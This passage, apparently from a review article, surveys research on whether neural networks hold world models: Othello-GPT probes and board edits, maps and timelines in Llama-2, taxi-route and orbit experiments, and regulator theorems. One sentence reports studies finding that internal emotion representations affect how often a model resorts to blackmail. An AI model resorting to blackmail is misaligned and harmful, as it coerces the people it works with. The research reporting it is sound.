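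### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by changing that representation. They took an unfinished game, chose a disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because the network partly restored the original board after each one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare a transformer's activations to scratch paper that many layers read from and write on.

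The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board. If ten moves were legal, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the unedited network, judged against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68.

They then tried 1,000 boards that can never arise in legal play. Errors averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Memorised patterns can't easily explain this result, since the training games could not have included these positions.

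Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the vector of activations at a layer, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. After this edit changed a disc's owner, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. After it erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal.

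By these tests, Othello-GPT has a causal world model, but probably not a causally complete one. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the internal board still worked in these late positions, averaging only 0.112 errors. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, and researchers have used behavioural tests on Othello models to investigate how much the shortcuts matter.

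*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on a test that matches a model's features to the board without supervision, and their features were very similar. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small network. But the researchers trained these models on Othello moves too, so the result is only weak evidence about what a language model learns from ordinary text.

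In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces. They concluded that in most of the networks, the positions the probes found had no causal role in predicting moves.

One test pitted each network against a program that always chose the legal move that would make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If a network relied on that board, this opponent should have provoked many illegal moves. Instead, all 12 networks trained on random games made illegal moves in fewer games against this program than against an opponent that moved at random. One network trained on ten million games did so in 54% of games against the program and 67% against the random opponent.

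These probes read only the last layer, but the most successful Othello edits began in the middle of the network, so the chess networks might use a representation of the board that the probes missed. Even so, the result shows why measuring a probe's accuracy cannot replace an intervention.

### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT's world is a board of 64 squares. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from Meta's Llama-2 language models, which had learned from ordinary text.

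They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations. Other probes predicted when 37,539 historical figures had died. Four smaller datasets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, the release dates of artworks and the dates of news headlines.

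The researchers scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's squared error with the error from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared error ÷ squared error of the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that predicts no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.911 on world places and 0.835 on years of death. It scored only 0.359 on places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made scores noticeably lower.

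Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a high score might not mean the model has a map. If the model's activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn during training that France is at about 47° north and 2° east, and put every French town there. The score would still be high because most places are fairly close to the middle of their country, but the coordinates would come from the probe.

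To test this, they trained probes without any examples from one country, then used them to predict the positions of places there. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right position. When they left out a century of historical figures instead, the error barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119.

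They called the result for places weak evidence that the model contains the geometry. A hierarchy of categories could also produce that result. For example, if the activations recorded that a Norwegian town was in Scandinavia, a probe trained without any Norwegian towns could still place it near Sweden.

### How much comes from word statistics

Another possibility is that the text already contained the map. Articles about neighbouring towns mention the same languages, foods and weather, and biographies of people from the same period mention the same wars and inventions. Researchers could recover rough maps from such patterns long before today's language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Gurnee and Tegmark's study as not yet showing that the world model is learned.

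Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, carried out the missing comparison using static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so no network processed the name. He then trained the same kind of linear probe on these averages for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures.

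| Representation | R² for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.835 |

Llama-2 is clearly better, but Barenholtz found that most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, all the representations he tested were poor at ordering places or people, which is where a real map or timeline should help most.

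Some of Llama-2's advantage also comes from identifying what a name refers to, which does not require a map. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep such places separate. These matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates.

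This largely defeats the argument that a language model must have gone beyond word statistics if a probe can read coordinates from it, but it does not show that the model has no map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why. It argues that how often two words for times or places appear together depends mainly on the distance between those times or places. "January" appears with "February" more often than with "July", and so on around the year, so the vectors for the months form a circle. By the same reasoning, historical dates form a curve and places form a curved sheet. The paper proves this for word vectors and finds that its predictions also hold for larger models.

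On this account, the map is still a map even though it comes from co-occurrence statistics, and the paper argues that language models use its geometry in their calculations. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, such a world model could be causal even if it did not count as learned.

The evidence for causation is weaker here than for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to a place's location or an event's date, and they consider this very strong evidence that the model uses the information. They also intervened on some of these neurons, but it is much harder to tell whether an edit has worked in a language model, because no rule specifies what the model should write if someone moves Paris 500 kilometres east in its activations. In Othello, the rules specify exactly which moves should follow from an edited board.

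Researchers have since extended probing to newer models and other subjects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses linear and nonlinear probes to look for object positions. Barenholtz discusses two 2026 studies of inner states. Sofroniew and colleagues found activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict which emotion a story character feels, and Tagliabue and colleagues found activations in 25 open-weight models that predict whether a sentence describes pain.

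Static word vectors did well on these tasks too. Given one sentence about pain and one control sentence, they scored the pain sentence higher 85% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did about as well at recognising emotions in stories whose author had been told never to name the emotion. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication. Stories about grief evidently share enough vocabulary for the vectors to recognise the emotion even when the word "grief" never appears.

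Both studies also report that the representations affect what the models do, including how often a model resorts to blackmail. Word vectors cannot explain these effects, and Barenholtz does not claim that they do. The newer studies have made interventions more important, because a probe's success on a large modern model is no more conclusive than on Llama-2.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition covers only the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Andreas suggests treating world models as a matter of degree instead, according to the questions they can answer. He illustrates this with three models of the solar system:

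- A map shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun. It can answer a great many questions that its maker never considered, such as how much farther from the sun Saturn is than Mercury, but it cannot show where the planets will be next month.
- An orrery is a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. It can answer questions about the future, such as when the next eclipse will happen. But its maker built the orbits into the gears, so it is useless for working out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places.
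- A simulator calculates the planets' movements from the laws of physics. It can answer questions about imaginary solar systems, at the cost of much more computation and more work to set up.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* summarises a blog post by Andreas and adds a look-up table below the map. The table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions.

In the corridor, a network with a map encodes that the agent is in cell 4. A network with an orrery can also predict that moving left would take the agent to cell 3. A network would need a simulator to predict what would happen if someone added a sixth cell or made the floor slippery. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say their definition covers the map type. A latent dynamics model, by contrast, has to be at least an orrery to be useful for planning.

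Andreas places language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and suggests that they may get further when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Part of his evidence is another experiment from his 2021 study with Li and Nye, in which a text gives instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. A probe recovered a beaker's exact contents about 75% of the time. Assuming that the contents never change would be right 63% of the time, so the language model's internal representations reflected at least some of the changes.

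Critics replied that a probe could do nearly as well if the model only recorded whether an instruction had emptied each beaker. Andreas accepts much of this, though he says none of the purely verbal shortcuts his group tried fully matched the probe. Language models could also do the critics' harder version of the task if their training data included code as well as ordinary text. Andreas thinks the models probably combine shallow tricks with some deeper tracking.

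Andreas's clearest example of the limits comes from editing facts. Researchers can change a language model's activations so that it treats Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but the model's representation of Google does not change to match. He compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to stay consistent. A simulator would have to compute the consequences, including that Google needs a new chief executive.

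Mitchell places the geographic information in word vectors at the level of maps, and the ability to track who is doing what in a story at the level of orreries. She knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulators. She also notes that a map or an orrery is useful only to someone who can read it, which raises the question of what reads it inside a network. In Othello-GPT, the later layers read the board representation, since editing it changes the moves they produce. For the maps in large language models, researchers have not yet identified the reader as precisely.

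## Do models that predict well also learn the underlying rules?

Researchers can also look for a world model without examining activations, by giving a trained network sequences of moves and checking whether its answers fit one consistent world. This behavioural approach avoids arguments about which probe to use, but a program can answer correctly almost every time without keeping track of anything.

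*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect Four. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, and the game continues until the whole board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so it would get a nearly perfect score on a test that counted legal moves.

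### Same state, same continuations

Their alternative is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. Otherwise, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of the five-cell corridor and the rules forbid walking into a wall. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to cell 2, so a network trained on logs of legal moves should accept the same continuations after either one. "Right, right" leads to cell 3. Left and right are legal in both cell 2 and cell 3, so checking only the next move cannot distinguish them. A longer continuation can, because three moves right are legal from cell 2 but not from cell 3.

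Vafa and colleagues turned this into three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Compression precision** is the share of cases in which the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state.
- **Distinction recall** uses sequences that lead to different states. It is the share of the continuations that truly distinguish them that the network also accepts after one and rejects after the other.
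- **Distinction precision** is the share of the differences in the network's answers that are real.

Networks rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if every token in it had a probability above 1%.

### A map of Manhattan from taxi directions

Vafa and colleagues applied the scores to transformers trained only on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

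The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections a linear probe identified | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 0%, 1% and 10% detours |
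|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99%, 69%, 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96%, 52%, 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99%, 99%, 100% |

All three networks have excellent scores on the older tests, shown in the second and third columns. Their scores on the newer tests differ, and those scores match the results under detours.

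The researchers also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. Their program started with the real intersections and added false streets only when real ones could not account for a route. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. When the researchers added random errors to perfect routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the false streets.

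Despite its strange map, that network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three turns out of four. The two networks that handled detours poorly had been trained only on efficient routes. Their training data never included a legal but wasteful turn, so training did not push them to give such turns a probability above 1%. Some of their low scores may therefore reflect a preference for efficient routes as well as errors in what they learned about the streets.

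The results for Othello were similar. A network trained on random games did well on these scores and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games scored badly and failed immediately when forced to detour.

### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity object that the 1% threshold is arbitrary. In chess, they test only whether a network is "sound", meaning that its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single illegal top choice shows that a network is unsound, so they built opponents that play only legal moves and search for a sequence that produces one.

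In ordinary test games, networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. They were also tested against opponents that tried to force illegal moves. The strongest of these opponents chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on ten million random games. None of the 24 networks tested was sound, meaning that every one of them could be led to make an illegal move.

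A network trained on 16 million human games looked much better at first, losing to the opponent in only about 38% of games that began with openings from the training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, it lost 86%. The network had apparently seemed reliable because it steered play towards familiar positions. Some other networks became unreliable soon after a game passed 150 moves, the longest length in their training data, which suggests they were not simply applying the rules to the current board.

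This test is strict because the opponent can read the network's probabilities and a single mistake in a long game counts as a failure. The results rule out a perfect set of internal rules, but a network could fail it and still track most boards correctly.

### The inductive bias probe

All these tests use the task the network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network carries over to a new task. Many rules can fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on. A network that has learned the states of a world should tend towards rules that depend on the state.

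Their inductive bias probe, unlike a linear probe, retrains the whole network. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. A program assigns each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. It picks 100 sequences and gives each one the label of the state it leads to.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the trained network on these 100 examples, which means continuing to adjust the weights for the new task.
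4. It records the copy's predictions, ŷ, for other sequences.
5. It repeats the process with new labels until it has used 100 datasets.

Two scores summarise the predictions for pairs of sequences, x and x′. One measures the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB), the other the inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = P(ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states)

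In the corridor, "right" and "right, right, left" both end in cell 2, so they should always get the same prediction. "Right" and "right, right" end in different cells, so they should get different predictions in the datasets where those cells have different labels. A network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB, so both scores are necessary. Different states share a random label about half the time, so even a perfect network would have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

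One of their test worlds is almost identical to the corridor. An agent starts at the left end of a line of up to five cells and can move left, move right or stay put, but can't walk into a wall. The other test world is Othello. After ordinary training, the networks' top predictions were legal moves 100% of the time in the corridor and over 99% of the time in Othello.

| Network | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
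|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer's earlier training on Othello lowered its D-IB score on the game and did not raise its other Othello score. In the corridor, scores also fell as the researchers added cells.

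The networks seemed to confuse states that allow the same next moves. In the corridor, cells 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, so a network can predict legal moves without telling these cells apart. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to report the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

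These scores depend on the details of the fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85, and its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. On a more natural task, reporting which colour had more discs, the fine-tuned transformer was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Earlier training had evidently taught the fine-tuned transformer something useful about the board, even though it scored poorly on random labels.

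### The orbit experiment

The best-known result in Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper concerns planets. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned that law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine each planet's next position from its mass, relative position and relative velocity, so these quantities make up the state. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs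 for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which follows

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment with thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

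Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had a separate law for each sample. That may go too far, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly error. The five odd formulas are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network was following five other laws.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

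In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no built-in information that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. After training, a linear probe could only partly recover the coordinates from the tokens' vectors, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

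Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to limit the build-up of errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use:

- With 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9).
- With only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9).

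The network with the longer history had therefore learned something like Kepler's account, and it predicted orbits better than the more Newtonian network, so a model that predicts better has not necessarily learned the deeper law.

The result with two positions is a little less surprising than it looks, because a network that predicts the next position well from the last two has already done much of the calculation needed to find the force. For example, a body that was at 0 and is now at 1 will next be at 2 if no force acts on it. If it reaches only 1.9, the missing 0.1 reflects the force. All the suns in these simulations also had the same mass, so the experiment could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

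Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues make a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. The same kind of probe on the raw input reached 0.45, and the fully fine-tuned network only 0.05.

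Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning showed that information about speed and distance had become harder to read, while information about mass remained. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In another experiment, with simulated supernovae, the results after fine-tuning instead overstated what the original network had learned. The original network predicted the explosions poorly, and a linear probe found almost nothing in it, but the fine-tuned network still scored well because it had learned the new task from scratch.

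This seriously challenges the inductive bias probe, but it does not explain everything. The data on our solar system were narrow, but Vafa and colleagues' larger force experiment used stars of many masses and still produced false laws. The linear probe was also off by about 25% on average, and the formula Internò and colleagues recovered from it has an unexplained term in addition to 1/r².

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Based on the replies, a network trained on orbits can probably represent force. But neither reply shows that such a network will apply Newton's law when it has to learn a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

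### Are these models "bags of heuristics"?

Vafa and colleagues suggest that their networks rely on many narrow rules instead of one general model. They cite two 2024 studies that looked inside networks and reached similar conclusions, one by jylin04 and colleagues on Othello-GPT and one by Nikankin and colleagues on arithmetic. This "bag of heuristics" reading explains why a network can do well on familiar sequences and fail after a single detour.

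A network that fails a test for one world model may still have another. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to specify in advance which model to test for. A network that fits ellipses fails a test for Newtonian forces, but an ellipse is more coherent than a set of unrelated heuristics. A network that groups cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor together uses a coarse description of the state, which may be all its training required.

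A network can also combine a world model with shortcuts, as Othello-GPT seems to. The claim that a network has learned only a bag of heuristics is most convincing when it fails in many unrelated ways, as the taxi networks trained on efficient routes did.

### Changing the architecture or the training

Training on next-token prediction does little to make a network distinguish states that allow the same next move, so some researchers have changed the training task. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) train transformers to predict several future tokens at once. They argue mathematically that this makes the activations for different histories more similar when those histories lead to the same future.

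Training a model to predict two steps at once can also create false shortcuts. In a small example with the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, it also strengthened a link from A to D that never appeared in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning to reach E from one affected the other. To address this, Zhong and colleagues add penalties that keep the network's predicted future activations close to the activations it later has, and close to the vectors of the correct tokens.

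They tested this on maps of street networks with 100 intersections. With ordinary training, the activations for different routes with the same destination and the same next position had an average similarity of 0.22, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Predicting four tokens raised the average to 0.32, and the extra penalties raised it to 0.38, which still leaves the network far from treating these routes as equivalent. They also report better resistance to disruption on Manhattan taxi routes.

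Teaching models the state more directly has not always helped. Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess networks to report the board as well as predict moves, but the extra training made almost no difference to how often opponents could force the networks into an illegal move.

Architecture can matter too. The LSTM, which keeps a running summary of the past much like the memory in Ha and Schmidhuber's system, scored best in the corridor. Its advantage disappeared in Othello, so the corridor result alone is not a good reason to prefer it. In the taxi and Othello experiments, training data had a larger and more consistent effect than architecture. Networks trained on random sequences recovered more of the structure than those trained on skilled games or efficient routes.

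### Why a probe can succeed when behaviour fails

A probe reads one piece of information from a network's activations and ignores the rest. Suppose a network represents its history with two numbers. After "right, right" they are (3, 0), and after "right, right, left, right" they are (3, 5). A probe that reads the first number correctly gives cell 3 both times. But if later layers also use the second number, the network may predict different continuations for the two histories. Its compression precision will then be low, even though the state is present in its activations.

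The network may also make its predictions without using the information. Balogh and Jelasity examined the illegal moves that a network trained on ten million random games made against the opponent that tried to mislead the board probe. Only 14% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network still made it.

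High average accuracy can also hide failures. A probe that identifies 91% of intersections still misses about one in eleven, so it can miss several on a taxi route that passes through dozens.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines linear probes with a behavioural test of the probabilities that language models give to actions. It also points out a difficulty with the behavioural test, which includes invalid actions even though the models learn only from valid plans.

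### How far the results apply to large language models

Most of this evidence comes from transformers with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one kind of sequence. It shows that near-perfect prediction does not prove a network has a coherent world model, which should hold for networks of any size. But it does not measure how often the large models of 2026 fail in the same way. These models learn from far more varied data, which seemed to help in the taxi experiment, and they can write out intermediate steps or draw up an explicit map before answering.

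Direct tests of language models are few and mostly old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often judged the same further clue differently depending on which set it had seen. Its score on this measure, called compression precision, was only 0.21, and the best model scored 0.53.

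Vafa and colleagues later gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked the models to predict the force at the other 440. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so the test largely measured whether they would recognise when to use it. The test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers could not run the full inductive bias probe because they could not fine-tune the models.

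The benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether language models can work out the laws of invented universes. An agent has to state a law as well as make predictions. In one run, the agent correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, but it also claimed that all 26 bodies attracted one another, when only the central one exerted any force. It scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation. By the agent's account, the central body was so much heavier than the others that their pull would hardly have changed the orbits, so it had little chance of noticing the mistake from its predictions.

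## Does having one kind of world model imply having the other?

Having one kind of world model does not generally imply having the other. A system can predict an environment without holding a readable description of its state, and a network can hold such a description without using it to predict anything. But several theorems show that skilled action requires information about the environment under certain conditions, and experiments have found internal world models in some networks trained to generate images or to act.

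### Five systems in one corridor

Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, the floor is not slippery, and the task is to name the agent's cell after a list of moves. A counter starts at 3, adds 1 for every move right (R), subtracts 1 for every move left (L), and ignores the walls.

The counter is correct on all 4 two-move sequences, because two moves take the agent no further than the end cells. It is correct on 6 of the 8 three-move sequences. After RRR, the agent is in cell 5 but the counter reads 6, and after LLL, the agent is in cell 1 but the counter reads 0. The counter is correct on only 18 of the 32 five-move sequences.

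Four other systems have different strengths:

- **A lookup table** lists the correct cell for every sequence of up to three moves. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries and no answer for longer sequences.
- **A transition table** lists the next cell for every combination of cell and move. It has 5 × 2 = 10 entries, and a program that applies it repeatedly gets sequences of any length right.
- **An image generator** draws the next view from the last view and the move, and stores no position. Cells 2, 3 and 4 look the same, so after one move right it has no way to work out whether the next move should bring the wall into view. It draws something plausible.
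- **A network** predicts entries in the agent's log from memorised rules. Some of its activations encode the cell, but none of its later calculations use them.

| System | Generates a view | Predicts the next cell from a cell and a move | Holds the current cell in readable form | Uses the cell it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | No | For 8 of 10 combinations | Until the agent walks into a wall | Yes |
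| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Transition table | No | Yes | Yes, while a program runs it | Yes |
| Image generator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network that ignores the cell | No | No | Yes | No |

The image generator is only a generative world model. The network meets the basic definition of an internal world model but not the "causal" condition. The counter uses the number it stores, but that number is a weighted sum of the moves, so the counter fails the "learned" condition.

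The lookup table is the hardest to classify. A person could work out all ten transitions from its entries, even though no part of the table represents a cell or the effect of a move. For example, the entries for R, RR and RRR show what moving right does in cells 3, 4 and 5. Whether the table has a world model depends on whether the term requires only that this information can be recovered, or also that the system represents it in a particular way.

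### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model goes back at least to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that does its job as well and as simply as possible must be isomorphic with the system it controls, meaning that the two match part by part.

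The theorem measures success by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Low entropy means a predictable outcome. Suppose a room is hot half the time and cold half the time. A regulator that cools the room when it is hot and heats it when it is cold always produces the same comfortable temperature, so the entropy is 0. If it chose between heating and cooling at random, the room would be comfortable only half the time, and the entropy would be at least 1 bit.

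Conant and Ashby's proof shows much less than their paper's title claims. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that it establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this list of responses as a model, but the list can give the same action for every state. An agent that has to reach cell 5 and stay there can move right every time, without distinguishing one cell from another.

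In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the title and summary of the theorem's original paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a maths paper. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops one of the theorem's assumptions, that the state and the regulator's action determine the outcome with certainty. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

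*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair the theorem by proving a version that covers every good regulator, not just the simplest ones. In this version, an agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to its sensors.

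These beliefs may be trivial. Suppose the goal is to stay out of cell 1 and the agent always moves right. If it starts anywhere in cells 2 to 5, it stays there, so an observer can credit it with the unchanging belief "I am somewhere in cells 2 to 5". Another observer, who considers only runs that start in cell 5, can credit the same agent with the belief "I am in cell 5". Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and treat the model as partly the observer's choice. This makes the theorem very general but of little use for finding out what is inside a particular network.

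Wentworth's repair adds an information bottleneck. If a regulator has limited information about the system, then under fairly general conditions an optimal regulator that keeps no unnecessary information must build a real internal model. The agent that always moves right needs no such model because its task never requires it to keep any information.

### What agents with many goals must encode

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, get a stronger result by requiring the agent to be good at many different goals, including long ones.

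The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to complete in order, such as "reach cell 1, then reach cell 5", or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

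The theorem states that anyone with access to such a policy can calculate an estimate, P̂, of every transition probability, P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a move works nine times out of ten, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 must encode that probability to within about 0.045. A much less successful agent must encode it about as accurately if its goals are deep enough. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals of depth 1,001 must encode the probability to within about 0.042.

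The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimate, which works by offering the agent bets. In the slippery corridor, it would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher picks a transition, such as moving right from cell 3 to cell 4, which succeeds with probability 0.9.
2. The agent receives an either-or goal. If its first action is left, it has to attempt the move ten times and succeed at most k times. If its first action is right, it has to attempt the move ten times and succeed more than k times.
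3. The researcher records only the first action.
4. The researcher repeats this for each k from 0 to 10 and finds the point where the agent's choice changes.

An optimal agent chooses whichever outcome is more likely. The chance of more than 8 successes in 10 tries is 74%, so the agent moves right when k is 8. The chance of more than 9 is 35%, so it moves left when k is 9. From the switch at 9 out of 10, the researcher can estimate that the move works 90% of the time, without looking at the agent's activations or counting how often the move works.

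The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For example, a move might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the agent through a trapdoor. For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so the agent could treat the trapdoor as if it did not exist.

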